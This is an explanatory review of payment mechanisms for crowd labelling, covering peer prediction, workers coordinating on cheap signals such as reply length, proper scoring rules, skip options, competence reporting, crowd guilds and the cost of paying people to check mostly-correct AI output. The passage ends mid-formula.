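Suppose Ana and Ben label the same two replies. For each reply, Ana gains a point if her answer matches Ben's, and loses a point if it matches Ben's answer to the other reply. Her score is the average over the two replies. With careful work, she scores +1 in 28.5% of cases, −1 in 1.6% and 0 in the rest. If she answers "safe" both times, her gains and losses cancel and she always scores 0. A platform that pays a bonus for any score of 0 or more would therefore pay her 98.4% of the time for careful work and every time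 for answering "safe" without doing any work.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require *stochastic dominance*. For every possible pass mark, honesty must give a worker at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy, assuming that the colleague is honest. Honesty is then the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, including letter grades, even for workers who dislike risk. None of the existing rules they examined meets this requirement without strong assumptions about how workers' opinions are related.

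One remedy is to let the score set the worker's chance of winning a prize in a lottery. A score halfway between the lowest and highest possible values gives a 50% chance, so the strategy with the best average score also has the best chance of winning. But a single lottery discards most of the information in the score. With output agreement on 100 items, this makes a change in effort ten times harder to distinguish from luck. Dividing the items into groups and running a lottery for each recovers some of the lost information.

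Zhang and colleagues' own rule, *enforced agreement*, loses less. The platform decides in advance how many answers of each kind it will count, say 50 "safe" and 50 "unsafe" out of 100. If Ana gives 66 "safe" answers, the platform changes 16 of them, chosen at random, to "unsafe" and then pays for plain agreement. If Ben is honest, Ana matches him on about 70% of the replies if she works carefully, but on only 50% if she always answers "safe", because the platform then reverses half of her answers. For questions with two answers, Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty is stochastically dominant if seeing an answer makes a worker think it more likely that a colleague saw it too. The proof does not extend to questions with three or more answers.

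They also simulated 50 workers who each did 50 tasks and received a bonus for high scores. Enforced agreement produced a given level of effort for less money than any other rule they tried. This solves the problem of turning scores into pay, but workers can still coordinate on something other than the right answer.

### Cheap signals

The guarantees for these rules assume that a worker's only information about each item is the opinion formed by examining it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object that people notice other things too. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. These features may reveal little about quality, but everyone can see them, so students can use them to coordinate their reports.

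Suppose Ana and Ben label every reply that is longer than average "unsafe", and half of the replies are that long. They always match, while chance agreement is 50%, so the corrected rule pays each of them 50 cents per reply for no effort. Careful work pays 27 cents per reply and takes effort worth 10 cents. The rule based on determinants pays them more than three times as much for using length as for careful work. With a target of 50 "safe" and 50 "unsafe" answers, enforced agreement leaves their labels unchanged and gives them a perfect score.

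Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no *universal* rule avoids this problem if it has no trusted answers. A universal rule works with any group of at least three workers and does not require the platform to know how their opinions are related. The proof is short:

1. Take any pattern of agreement that honest, careful opinions could produce.
2. In some other situation, a free signal produces exactly the same pattern.
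3. The platform sees only the reports, so it pays the same in both cases.
4. If workers have access to both kinds of information, they earn the same by reporting the free signal and save the effort of careful work.

Every worker is then better off if they all report the free signal. Economists say that the honest equilibrium is *Pareto dominated*.

The theorem shows that every universal rule fails in some situation, but not necessarily in all of them. If workers often disagree about the only low-effort signal, such as whether a reply sounds aggressive, careful work may still pay more. Honest work can also remain an equilibrium. Workers who cannot communicate may never settle on a particular signal, but the platform cannot tell from the reports alone whether they have settled on one.

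### Adding occasional trusted checks

A platform with a few trusted answers can combine them with peer prediction. It checks an answer against the supervisor's with some probability *p* and uses peer prediction otherwise. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare this with a simpler scheme that pays for agreement with the supervisor on checked answers and a flat sum for all others.

In the example, suppose a checked answer pays $1 for matching the supervisor, minus the agreement expected by chance. On average, a careful worker earns 33.6 cents from a check and a worker who judges answers by length earns nothing, assuming length is unrelated to safety. If unchecked answers earn flat pay, careful work is worth its 10 cents of effort when 33.6*p* exceeds 10, so *p* must be above about 30%. This holds whatever Ben does, which makes careful work a dominant strategy.

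If the platform uses the corrected agreement rule for unchecked answers, workers who all use length earn 50(1 − *p*) cents per reply, while careful workers earn 33.6*p* + 26.9(1 − *p*) − 10 cents. Careful work is the better-paid equilibrium only when *p* exceeds 58%. Peer prediction nearly doubles the number of checks needed because the checks have to outweigh the pay workers get for coordinating on length.

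Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under conditions they consider natural, no universal peer prediction rule they knew of needs fewer checks than flat pay. Two of them and a colleague had earlier used such a system in a large class for three years and found that it worked well.

The comparison depends on which equilibrium the workers choose. If Ana and Ben trusted each other to read carefully, peer prediction would need no checks in this example, since careful work pays 27 cents for 10 cents of effort. The result matters if workers are likely to find the equilibrium that pays them best, as many players in *Trick or Treat* did. The comparison also counts only the supervisor's time and treats rewards as free, which makes more sense for marks in a class than for wages.

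Xu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. In their model, workers can choose any level of effort, the platform cannot fine them, and pay depends on how many other workers a worker outscores. They ask how many tasks a supervisor would have to check to motivate workers as cheaply as peer prediction does. They simulated 50 workers who each did 50 tasks, with five workers per task. At a moderate level of effort, both output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the tasks. A method that subtracts chance agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%.

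These simulations assume that workers honestly report what they see and all put in the same effort. Under those assumptions, agreement measures effort well because each worker's score draws on many comparisons. The model leaves out signals that workers could observe with little effort, so the results do not show how peer prediction would perform if workers coordinated on them. Comparing workers may greatly reduce the supervision a platform needs if it can prevent such coordination. Otherwise, the platform would do better to rely on trusted checks.

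The supervision tree also combines peer comparison with trusted answers, but it treats workers differently by level. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that its single, honest equilibrium depends on this difference, whereas in their own schemes every worker faces the same chance of a trusted check. The unequal treatment also protects the tree against low-effort signals such as the length of a reply, because the workers at the top lose money if they judge by length.

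### Experts judged by less informed colleagues

Workers who know better are penalised when their colleagues share a mistake, as in the supervision tree. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If eight in ten colleagues say Florida and one says Maine, an expert paid for agreement earns eight times as much by giving the wrong answer.

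Paying more for matches makes this worse, because it increases the expert's reward for saying Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck see the same danger in essay grading, where reviewers probably agree more about grammar than about quality.

The solution relies on experts usually knowing what the others will say. Someone who has looked up the answer knows that most people will guess Florida, and a careful reviewer can tell what grade a hasty one would give. The platform asks workers for their own answer and, optionally, for the answers that less informed colleagues would give. It pays mainly for information that those colleagues' answers do not already contain.

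Kong and Schoenebeck describe an example in which paying reviewers for all the information their reports share gives them hardly any reason to judge an essay's quality. Ten reviewers can judge an essay's length, its writing or its quality. Length is obvious and unrelated to quality. Good essays are well written 80% of the time. Reviewers judge the writing correctly 90% of the time, but the quality only 70% of the time. Kong and Schoenebeck use Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much one set of reports reveals about another. A reviewer who judges all three shares 0.931 units with a colleague who does the same. One who judges only the length and writing shares 0.919 units, almost 99% as much.

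The difference is clearer when the platform compares only essays with the same length and writing grades. Among well-written essays, for instance, a reviewer who looks only at the writing has little basis for telling them apart, while a careful one can identify those with weak content. The careful reviewer now shares 0.0115 units of information with a colleague's judgement of quality, 2.8 times the hasty reviewer's 0.0041.

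The platform then has to pay enough for this small amount of information to cover the reviewers' effort. In the example, judging quality takes two efficient reviewers 5 units of effort and the other eight 10 units. The cheapest payment rule pays about 424 per unit of information about quality, 0.56 per unit about writing and almost nothing for length. An efficient reviewer earns 5 for judging quality, which just covers the effort, and 1.86 for stopping at the writing, which takes 2 units of effort. The other eight would not earn enough to cover their effort at any level, so they do nothing. The payments therefore select the efficient reviewers without testing anyone. But the platform has to know how much effort each level takes the reviewers to set the rates, and at 424 per unit, small errors in estimating the information about quality become large errors in pay.

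For a single question, such as the one about Africa, the platform cannot measure how reports are related across tasks. It asks workers to forecast how colleagues at each level of knowledge will answer, and rewards them using a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts pay best. The expert can forecast the answers of both those who guess and those who know, while someone who guesses Florida can forecast only the answers of other guessers. The platform also penalizes workers whose forecasts differ from those of colleagues who gave the same answers, which discourages them from misreporting what they know.

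Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantees require several assumptions:

- Better-informed workers know what less informed ones would say.
- At least two workers find it worthwhile to acquire the best information, so that each has someone to be compared with.
- In the version for several tasks, the tasks look alike to workers before they start.
- The platform knows which kinds of information are cheap and which are expensive, or has enough tasks to learn this from the reports. The analysis of the learning version assumes an unlimited number.
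- In the version for a few tasks, seeing an answer makes a worker think it more likely that others saw it too, even among tasks with the same cheap signals.
- In the version for a single question, workers start from the same beliefs, and those who see different things expect different answers from their colleagues.

Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms use this extra knowledge about the workers' information, so they can overcome the problem of low-effort signals, which universal rules cannot. Kong and Schoenebeck had not tested them with real workers. They suggest a simpler version in which the low-effort answers come from workers given only 15 seconds per item or from a machine learning model, and the platform pays the other workers for what they add.

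A platform that suspects workers of judging replies by length could similarly apply the chance correction separately to long and short replies. Ana and Ben would then earn nothing by calling every long reply unsafe, because they would give the same answer throughout each group. Careful work would still earn them 27 cents per reply. But they could switch to a signal the platform has not thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck concede that their key assumption may fail if less informed workers agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, because an expert could not predict it.

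## Letting workers report doubt and competence, and ranking them by skill

The annotator with school-level chemistry cannot meet a 10% error target on drug interactions, but she may know which of her answers are doubtful. Suppose she is 90% sure of her answer on a third of the pairs and 60% sure on the rest, and that her confidence is accurate. If she only gives an answer for each pair, 30% of her labels are wrong and the platform can't tell which. If she also states how sure she is, the platform can keep the third she is 90% sure of and send the others to a pharmacist. Her overall error rate still misses the target, but her reports are honest and much more useful.

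### Paying for an honest probability

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability earns the most on average. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use one that pays

2*sx* − *x*².

Here *x* can be the annotator's stated probability that her answer is right, and *s* is 1 if a check finds it right and 0 if not. If the unit is a dollar and she is really 60% sure, her options include:

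| Stated probability | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | −25 cents | 35 cents |
| 60% | 84 cents | −36 cents | 36 cents |
| 90% | 99 cents | −81 cents | 27 cents |
| 100% | 100 cents | −100 cents | 20 cents |

If *p* is her true probability and she reports *x*, her average payment is 2*px* − *x*², which equals *p*² − (*x* − *p*)². The second term is zero when *x* = *p*, so she earns *p*² on average if she reports honestly and less if she doesn't. The rule also rewards knowledge, since *p*² is 25 cents at 50%, 36 cents at 60% and 81 cents at 90%.

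The formula also has two weaknesses. Misstating a probability by ten percentage points costs a worker only one cent, which few would notice. A platform that cannot fine workers also has to add a dollar to every payment, so someone who never reads the question and honestly reports 50% earns $1.25 on average.

### Skipping a question

Many formulas are proper scoring rules, and the general theory does not single one out. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, look for the best rule when workers, instead of stating a probability, can click "I'm not sure". The platform chooses a threshold *T* and wants workers to answer when their confidence is above *T* and to skip when it is below. It mixes *G* golden questions in with the others and calculates the bonus from those alone:

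- The bonus starts at *T*^*G* times the maximum.
- Each right answer multiplies it by 1/*T*.
- A skipped question leaves it unchanged.
- Any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

With three golden questions, a threshold *T* of 1/2 and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with each right answer and drops to zero after any wrong one. If a worker has probability *p* of getting a golden question right, answering it multiplies her expected bonus by *p/T*, while skipping it leaves her expected bonus unchanged. She therefore gains by answering exactly when *p* is above *T*. On a two-way question, even a guess is right half the time, so the threshold has to be higher than 1/2. With a threshold of 0.8, the chemistry annotator raises her expected bonus by 12.5% when she answers a question she is 90% sure of, and lowers it by 25% when she answers one she is 60% sure of.

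Losing the whole bonus for one mistake seems needlessly harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that nothing milder satisfies a modest condition they call *no free lunch*. It requires the minimum payment, taken here as zero, only when every golden question that the worker tried to answer turns out wrong. The proof goes as follows:

1. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must be indifferent between answering and skipping. The pay for skipping therefore equals *T* times the pay for a right answer plus (1 − *T*) times the pay for a wrong one.
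2. Suppose a worker gets one golden question wrong and skips the rest. By the no-free-lunch condition, the pay is zero.
3. Now suppose the worker answers one of the skipped questions. By step 1, the weighted average of the two possible payments must still be zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this for the other questions shows that one wrong answer always means no bonus.
4. With nothing paid after a wrong answer, step 1 requires a right answer to pay 1/*T* times as much as a skip.

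The rule also pays random guessers less than any other rule that gives workers the right incentive to answer or skip. An obvious alternative adds up separate payments for each golden question, with half as much for a skip as for a right answer when *T* is 1/2. With the same 80-cent maximum, it pays 40 cents on average to someone who guesses on two-way questions and 40 cents to someone who skips everything. The multiplying rule cuts both amounts to 10 cents.

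Shah and Zhou prove that a platform must pay something to workers who skip every question if it wants them to admit when they know nothing. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who was unsure about every question would lose nothing by guessing.

Paying for skips becomes expensive when the threshold is high. To keep only answers with at most a 10% chance of error, the platform would set *T* at 0.9. With three golden questions, a worker who skips everything then gets 58 of the 80 cents, while one who reads carefully and is 95% sure of every answer averages 69 cents. The extra 11 cents may not be enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Shah and Zhou's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that workers already have beliefs about every question and only decide whether to reveal them. With 20 golden questions, skipping everything pays only about 10 cents, but the careful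 worker then has a 64% chance of losing the entire bonus. Shah and Zhou argue that such luck averages out for people who do dozens of small tasks a day, and they adapt the formula for workers who dislike risk.

Nine experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the rule on tasks ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 people worked under each of three arrangements, for a total of 945 completed tasks. The first group had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount per right answer. The second could skip questions and worked under the multiplying rule. The third could also state how confident they were, for example "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure", and worked under an extended version of the rule.

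The groups that could skip questions had a much lower error rate on the ones they answered, and total pay was about the same or lower. Some of the drop in errors is automatic, because people skip the hard questions. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined the answers of three to eleven workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice experiments and counted errors over all questions. In most cases the skipping arrangement still produced fewer errors, often half as many or less. This suggests that doubtful answers can do more harm than good in a vote.

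The experiments changed both the buttons and the pay, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule. Workers might have skipped questions just as sensibly for a flat fee. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because workers worked under the rule only briefly and for small sums, and would need more time to understand it or find ways around it.

Skipping also depends on people judging their confidence well. Someone who is right 70% of the time but feels 95% sure will answer, and her mistakes will lower her bonus without her learning which beliefs to doubt. In simulations, Shah and Zhou added random errors to workers' self-assessments, and skipping still helped. Consistent overconfidence is a harder problem than random errors because it would push most doubtful answers over the threshold.

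### Approving several answers

On questions with more than two options, a worker may rule some out without knowing which of the others is right. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let workers tick every answer they think possible. In their example, one person thinks a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each had to choose one answer, they might pick "leopard" and "jaguar", but if each ticks two, "cheetah" is the only answer they share.

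A worker paid whenever the right answer is among the ticks would tick everything. Shah and colleagues therefore reduce the bonus by a fixed fraction *ρ* for each extra box ticked, and pay no bonus if the right answer is missing from any golden question. Suppose there is one golden question with four options, a bonus of $1 and a *ρ* of 20%. Someone who thinks the animal is a cheetah with probability 60% and a leopard with probability 40% has these choices:

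- Ticking only "cheetah" earns 60 cents on average.
- Ticking both earns 80 cents for certain.
- Ticking all four boxes earns 51 cents for certain.

If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, ticking only "cheetah" would earn 90 cents on average, so the worker would leave out the leopard. In general, the worker ticks options in order from the most likely, continuing as long as the next option's probability is more than a fraction *ρ* of the combined probability of that option and those already ticked.

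No payment rule can give workers an incentive to tick every option they consider possible, however unlikely, and no others. If an extra tick lowers the payment even slightly, workers gain by leaving out a sufficiently unlikely answer, and if it doesn't, they have no reason to leave anything out. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming that beliefs are coarse, meaning that workers either rule an option out or give it a probability above *ρ*. Under this assumption, of all the rules that get the right ticks, theirs pays the least to someone who ticks everything. With five golden questions in the example, that person would get less than 4 cents of the dollar.

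Shah and colleagues tested this in three experiments, on recognising languages, animals and textures, each with more than 200 Mechanical Turk workers. More than 40% of responses contained two or three ticks, so people understood that they could express partial knowledge. The researchers also gave some workers the same tick boxes with a fixed bonus, which separates the effect of the payment rule from that of the interface. The two groups responded differently in all three experiments. However, the statistical test treated responses as independent even though each person gave many, so the reported p-values (all below 0.01) overstate the strength of the evidence. Shah and colleagues left for later whether combining several workers' ticks gives more accurate labels, which is what matters most to a buyer.

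### Reporting one's own competence

Workers could also report their general level of skill once, instead of their doubt about each question. Meir and colleagues study this with the example of a home exam that students mark themselves. Each student knows their own competence *t*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives their expected score, and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher wants each student's grade to equal their *t*, but can call only a few students into class for a supervised test.

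They require three things of a grading scheme:

- Reporting *t* honestly must be at least as good as lying, whatever the other students do.
- An honest student must never get less than *t*.
- No grade may be lower than −*ξ*, where *ξ* is the largest fine the teacher can impose. If fines are impossible, *ξ* is zero.

Their solution uses a cutoff *γ*. Students who report *γ* or less all receive *γ* and take no test. The teacher tests a student who reports a higher *t* with probability

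(*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*).

Untested students receive what they reported, and so do those whose test confirms the report. Anyone the test contradicts receives −*ξ*.

For a labelling platform, *t* could be a worker's accuracy score and the grade could be pay. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and there are no fines. The platform tests a worker who reports 0.9 with probability 0.3/0.9, or one time in three. A worker who falsely reports 0.9 is therefore paid 0.9 two times in three and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.6. The testing probability rises with the reported score so that every exaggerated report above the cutoff earns 0.6 on average. A worker whose true score is 0.5 is paid 0.6 for reporting it, so lying brings no gain on average. A worker whose true score is 0.7 is paid 0.7 for reporting it and loses 0.1 on average by lying.

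A low cutoff means more tests, and a high cutoff means paying weak workers more than their competence. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the figures are:

| Cutoff *γ* | Average overpayment | Share tested without fines | Share tested with a fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

At a cutoff of 0.6, the platform tests about 9% of workers, but it pays all workers an average of 0.68 when their average competence is 0.5. The same cutoff costs less when fewer workers are very weak. Meir and colleagues apply the method to the published distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. They find that a teacher could keep average grade inflation below 5% of the full grade by testing 20% of students, even without fines.

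No scheme that meets the three requirements does better than a cutoff scheme, whatever the distribution of competence. For any such scheme, Meir and colleagues find a cutoff scheme that tests no more people and overpays no more. They first raise the punishment for lying to the maximum, which does not affect honest workers. They then set the cutoff *γ* to the most a liar can expect under the original scheme. Honest workers must receive at least *γ* on average, or they would lie, so the original scheme overpays weak workers by at least as much as the cutoff scheme does. A worker who honestly reports *t* must also receive at least *t* when untested. If the platform tests reports of *t* with probability *q*, someone who falsely reports *t* therefore expects at least (1 − *q*)*t* − *qξ*. This cannot be more than *γ*, so *q* must be at least (*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*), which is the testing probability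 of the cutoff scheme.

A platform without fines must therefore test everyone if some workers have zero competence and it wants no overpayment at all. Choosing a good cutoff requires some knowledge of the distribution, which the platform can estimate from the workers' reports. It sets each worker's cutoff using only the other workers' reports, so that no one can influence their own. With *n* workers, this adds at most 1/*n* to the average overpayment and requires no extra tests.

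However, a worker can sometimes do as well by lying as by being honest. A worker below the cutoff gets 0.6 by being honest and averages 0.6 by claiming 0.9, so one who likes risk might lie. The platform could test slightly more often to make lying unprofitable.

### When a test can be wrong

The cutoff scheme assumes that a test reveals competence exactly, but a short test cannot. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets exactly nine out of ten golden questions right only 39% of the time. If the platform treated any other score as proof of a lie, it would punish most honest workers.

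Meir and colleagues therefore relax the second requirement, so that an honest worker must get at least *t* on average instead of every time. In their simplest scheme, the platform tests a worker who reports *x* with probability *x*. It pays *x* + 1/4 without a test, and 2*s* − 3/4 after a test with score *s*. The average payment is then

1/4 + 2*xt* − *x*²,

which is the proper scoring rule from before plus a constant. A worker with a competence of 0.7 averages 0.74 by reporting it and 0.70 by claiming 0.9. The constant ensures that honest workers never average less than their competence.

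Noisy tests make the problem much harder. When competence is spread evenly, this scheme tests half of all workers, overpays by 0.083 on average, and can fine a worker up to 0.75. If tests were exact, the cutoff scheme could match that overpayment with the same largest fine by testing about 11% of workers. Meir and colleagues also give versions that overpay less but need larger fines or more tests, and they have not shown that these are the best possible.

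They conjecture that, if the platform cannot impose fines, no scheme does better than choosing at random between testing everyone and giving everyone full marks. If they are right, keeping the average overpayment to 0.18 would require testing 64% of workers, compared with 9% when tests are exact. The 64% figure is more realistic for labelling, where tests are short and fines are hard to collect. A longer test is closer to exact, but it uses more golden questions and more of the worker's time.

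Competence is also fixed in this model, so a student's score does not depend on whether they have a reason to try. An annotator who can reach 90% accuracy in a test may honestly report 0.9, collect the pay for it, and then guess on ordinary tasks. The scheme can therefore help a platform decide who should do which work, but it needs something like the penalties of a supervision tree to make workers do it carefully.

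### What abler checkers are worth

Once a platform knows who its most accurate workers are, it could put them on the upper levels of a supervision tree, where their answers decide other workers' pay. The loss formula of de Alfaro and colleagues gives an estimate of the benefit. In the tree of 10,000 workers with five tasks each and a $62.50 penalty, 5,000 workers are quick and 5,000 are slow, and their effort costs differ by a factor of three. Only 2,000 workers are above the bottom level, so quick workers could fill all those places.

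| | Quick and slow workers mixed at every level | Only quick workers above the bottom level |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of quick workers at the bottom | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Error rate of slow workers at the bottom | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Average error rate at the bottom | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Penalty that puts slow workers on target | about $87 | about $80 |

Everyone at the bottom level works a little more carefully when the checker is more accurate. But the average error rate at that level hardly changes, because promoting quick workers leaves a larger share of slow ones to do the ordinary labelling. The platform gains more if it also uses the checkers' answers. One in five tasks is answered by both a bottom-level worker and a checker, and keeping the checker's answer on those tasks lowers the average error rate over all tasks to 8.8%.

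Ranking workers by skill is also fairer to good workers. A quick worker at the bottom disagrees with a quick checker 8.4% of the time, compared with 14% when quick and slow workers are mixed, so fewer quick workers lose money for correct answers.

These gains are modest because the penalty already keeps slow checkers fairly accurate. Ranking matters more when pay has little effect on accuracy. If a quarter of workers cannot get below 20% error, keeping them out of the upper levels prevents their mistakes from weakening everyone else's incentives.

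### A guild of crowd workers

Ranking workers requires measuring their skill, which could take a lot of the supervisor's time. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) let workers do most of the measuring themselves. They modelled their system on medieval craft guilds, which certified their own members' skill, and built it into Daemo, an open-source crowdsourcing platform.

Every worker starts at level 1. The platform picks some of each worker's submissions at random and pays someone one level up to review them. Reviewers judge whether the work falls below the worker's level, matches it, or belongs one or two levels higher, and they suggest improvements. The platform converts these judgements into scores from 1 to 4 and promotes or demotes workers according to the average of their last ten reviews. Workers and reviewers do not know each other's identities. As in the supervision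 tree, workers do not know which submissions will be reviewed.

In the design, a 10% charge on each task pays for one review after every ten tasks. The platform also recommends higher wages for higher levels. Reviews count as tasks, so other members, including those on lower levels, sometimes review them. This is meant to restrain unfair reviewers. When nobody is available one level up, as at the start or at the top level, workers on the same level review each other's work.

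Whiting and colleagues recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk for a two-week field experiment and assigned them at random to a guild or a control group. Both groups received new tasks every day, reviewed one another's work and had a discussion forum. In the control group, there were no levels and workers never saw the reviews of their work. The researchers measured each worker's true accuracy with golden questions and compared it with the average review:

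| | Guild | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 15,176 | 13,427 |
| Average review score (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Correlation between reviews and measured accuracy | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The correlation was statistically significant in the guild (p < 0.001) but not in the control group (p = 0.09). Whiting and colleagues conclude that people review more carefully when their reviews affect someone's standing. Reviewers in the control group gave higher scores, which left less room to distinguish good workers from bad ones. The approval rate that Mechanical Turk displays for each worker, which buyers often rely on, did not significantly predict accuracy.

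The guild's advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. If reviews were equally informative in both groups, a gap at least as large as that between correlations of 0.36 and 0.18 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, even with 150 people in each. The number of workers in the comparison is also unclear. The final counts by level add up to 196 guild members (151 at level 1, 30 at level 2, 13 at level 3 and 2 at level 4), but Whiting and colleagues elsewhere give the guild's size as 104.

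The correlation of 0.36 between reviews and accuracy is useful but weak. Reviews account for about 13% of the variance in accuracy, so a platform that promoted workers on reviews alone would often choose the wrong people. Such mistakes would not be disastrous in a supervision tree, because the penalty also applies to everyone above the bottom level, but in a guild a poorly chosen reviewer influences who else gets promoted.

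The guild may also have made people work more accurately, but the evidence for this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The experiment changed several things at once, since guild members both had levels and received feedback. Whiting and colleagues found no sign that useful feedback or forum activity explained the workers' accuracy, and attribute the better reviews to the consequences those reviews had for other members.

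Those consequences also changed how people treated each other. Comments in the guild were shorter and more direct, while workers in the control group offered more sympathy. One guild member complained that level 2 reviewers were too harsh because they wanted to show that they deserved their rank. If higher levels pay better, reviewers might also be harsh to limit competition. Whiting and colleagues warn that a guild could become an oligarchy over time, which a two-week study was too short to reveal.

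### Managers and teaching assistants

Other systems rank workers but leave more decisions to trusted staff. *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes one for jobs that can take hours, such as extracting structured data from long documents. Giving the same job to five people and taking a vote would be too expensive, and the correct answer is seldom known in advance. Experienced workers therefore review the work of others, and a statistical model predicts where a review is most likely to be useful. In a large commercial project, this method found up to 118% more errors than random spot checks. A post about the project, also called *Argonaut* (2015), says it draws on experience from more than half a million hours of work.

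Reviewing suspicious work is a good way to find errors, but it can weaken workers' incentive to avoid them. A worker who learns what triggers a review can be careless wherever a review is unlikely. The supervision tree avoids this by choosing the shared task at random, but it finds fewer errors per check. A platform could choose some reviews at random and aim the rest at suspicious work.

*MobileWorks* (Kulkarni, Gutheim and colleagues, 2012) describes a platform that directs tasks to workers with the right expertise, aims to pay fair wages, and has workers manage one another. Whiting and colleagues point out that Argonaut still depends on human managers to decide promotions, and MobileWorks depends on them to settle the final answer to tasks that workers report as difficult. They see this as a limit on growth, and their guild replaces it with automatic promotion. But a manager who knows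 the right answers also provides an outside check, as the supervisor does in a tree. A guild whose top members review each other has no such check and could agree on a wrong standard.

Classroom peer grading shows how trusted graders can spend their limited time on the reviewers who most need checking. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) built Mechanical TA for a class of about 70 students who wrote an essay every week. Students first practise on calibration reviews. Teaching assistants then check the reviews of students who have not yet shown they can review well, and only spot-check the rest. If 60 of the 70 students have qualified, the other ten review only one another's essays, and assistants spot-check a tenth of the remaining essays, then the assistants read about 16 essays a week instead of 70. Wright and colleagues say that weekly essays would have been impossible if assistants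 had to grade them all.

A later version, *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024), also groups students by how well they grade. It estimates each student's grading ability with Bayesian statistics, uses these estimates to target spot checks by assistants, and lets students appeal their grades. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown report evidence from four offerings of a large undergraduate class that the system works.

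According to Dawson (2015), students found the calibration reviews helpful, but many still doubted that their classmates could judge their work, even though the course staff were satisfied with the reviews. Paid workers who lose money over a colleague's judgement would probably object more strongly.

None of these studies tests the supervision tree itself. None fines workers a fixed amount for disagreeing with a superior or compares ranking workers by skill with placing them at random. Their hierarchies are also shallow. Crowd Guilds had four levels, with only two people at the top, and in Mechanical TA the assistants supervised the students directly. A gradual rise in error rates from one level to the next would be hard to detect in hierarchies this small.

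## Paying people to check AI output that is usually right

A checker who approves every AI suggestion without reading it is right as often as the AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a careful checker can do better by at most one percentage point, so a reward for accuracy depends less on the checker's work as the AI gets better.

### Rewards for correct answers

Yin and colleagues study this problem in a simple model that builds on work by Bastani and Cachon (2025), who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. The checker chooses effort *e* between 0 and 1 and notices a wrong answer with probability *q(e)*. If the checker notices an error, they correct it. Otherwise, they submit the AI's answer. The submitted answer is therefore right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*).

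In the simplest case, *q(e)* = *e* and effort costs *e*²/2 per task. In dollars, finding half of the AI's errors takes 12.5 cents' worth of effort per task, and finding all of them takes 50 cents' worth. If the platform pays *R* for each correct answer, the checker expects to gain

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

More effort raises the expected reward at the rate *Rp* and raises the cost at the rate *e*, so the checker's best choice is *e* = *Rp*. To have checkers find half of the errors, the platform has to pay the following amounts:

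| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay for finding half of the errors | Average pay for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |

In both cases, a checker who reviews the answers earns only 25 cents more than one who approves everything. The platform needs that difference to motivate the checker. The rest of the money pays people for answers that the AI got right without them.

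The problem arises because the model rules out fines. If the platform could fine checkers for wrong answers, a $5 fine at the 10% error rate or a $50 fine at the 1% rate would produce the same effort, and the average fine would be 25 cents either way. But few people would risk a $50 fine on a task that takes 12.5 cents' worth of effort.

Without fines, a firm may even prefer a worse AI. Suppose each uncaught error costs the firm $2,000. If the AI errs 10% of the time, a reward of $10 per correct answer makes checkers find every error, and the firm spends $10 per task. If the AI errs 1% of the time, getting checkers to find every error would cost $100 per task. The firm does better to drop the checks and lose an average of $20 per task, but this is still twice what it spends with the worse AI.

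Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists this as one of three ways firms may respond. They may also delay adopting advanced AI, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures. The summary recommends AI with predictable weak spots, because people can then concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail. Suppose all the better AI's errors fall on one task in 20, checkers can recognise these tasks, and the AI gets 20% of them wrong. A reward of $2.50 on those tasks alone is then enough for checkers to find half of the errors, at an average cost of 11 cents per task across all tasks.

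### Other payments that depend on accuracy

A cleverer formula might seem to avoid the problem. Yin and colleagues therefore consider every rule under which pay depends only on which answers are correct and perhaps on chance, as long as a correct answer never lowers it. This includes random spot checks, bonuses with a pass mark and pay for agreeing with independent colleagues. They prove that keeping effort above a fixed level requires an average payment of at least

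*μ*⁻¹(*A*·log(1/*p*)).

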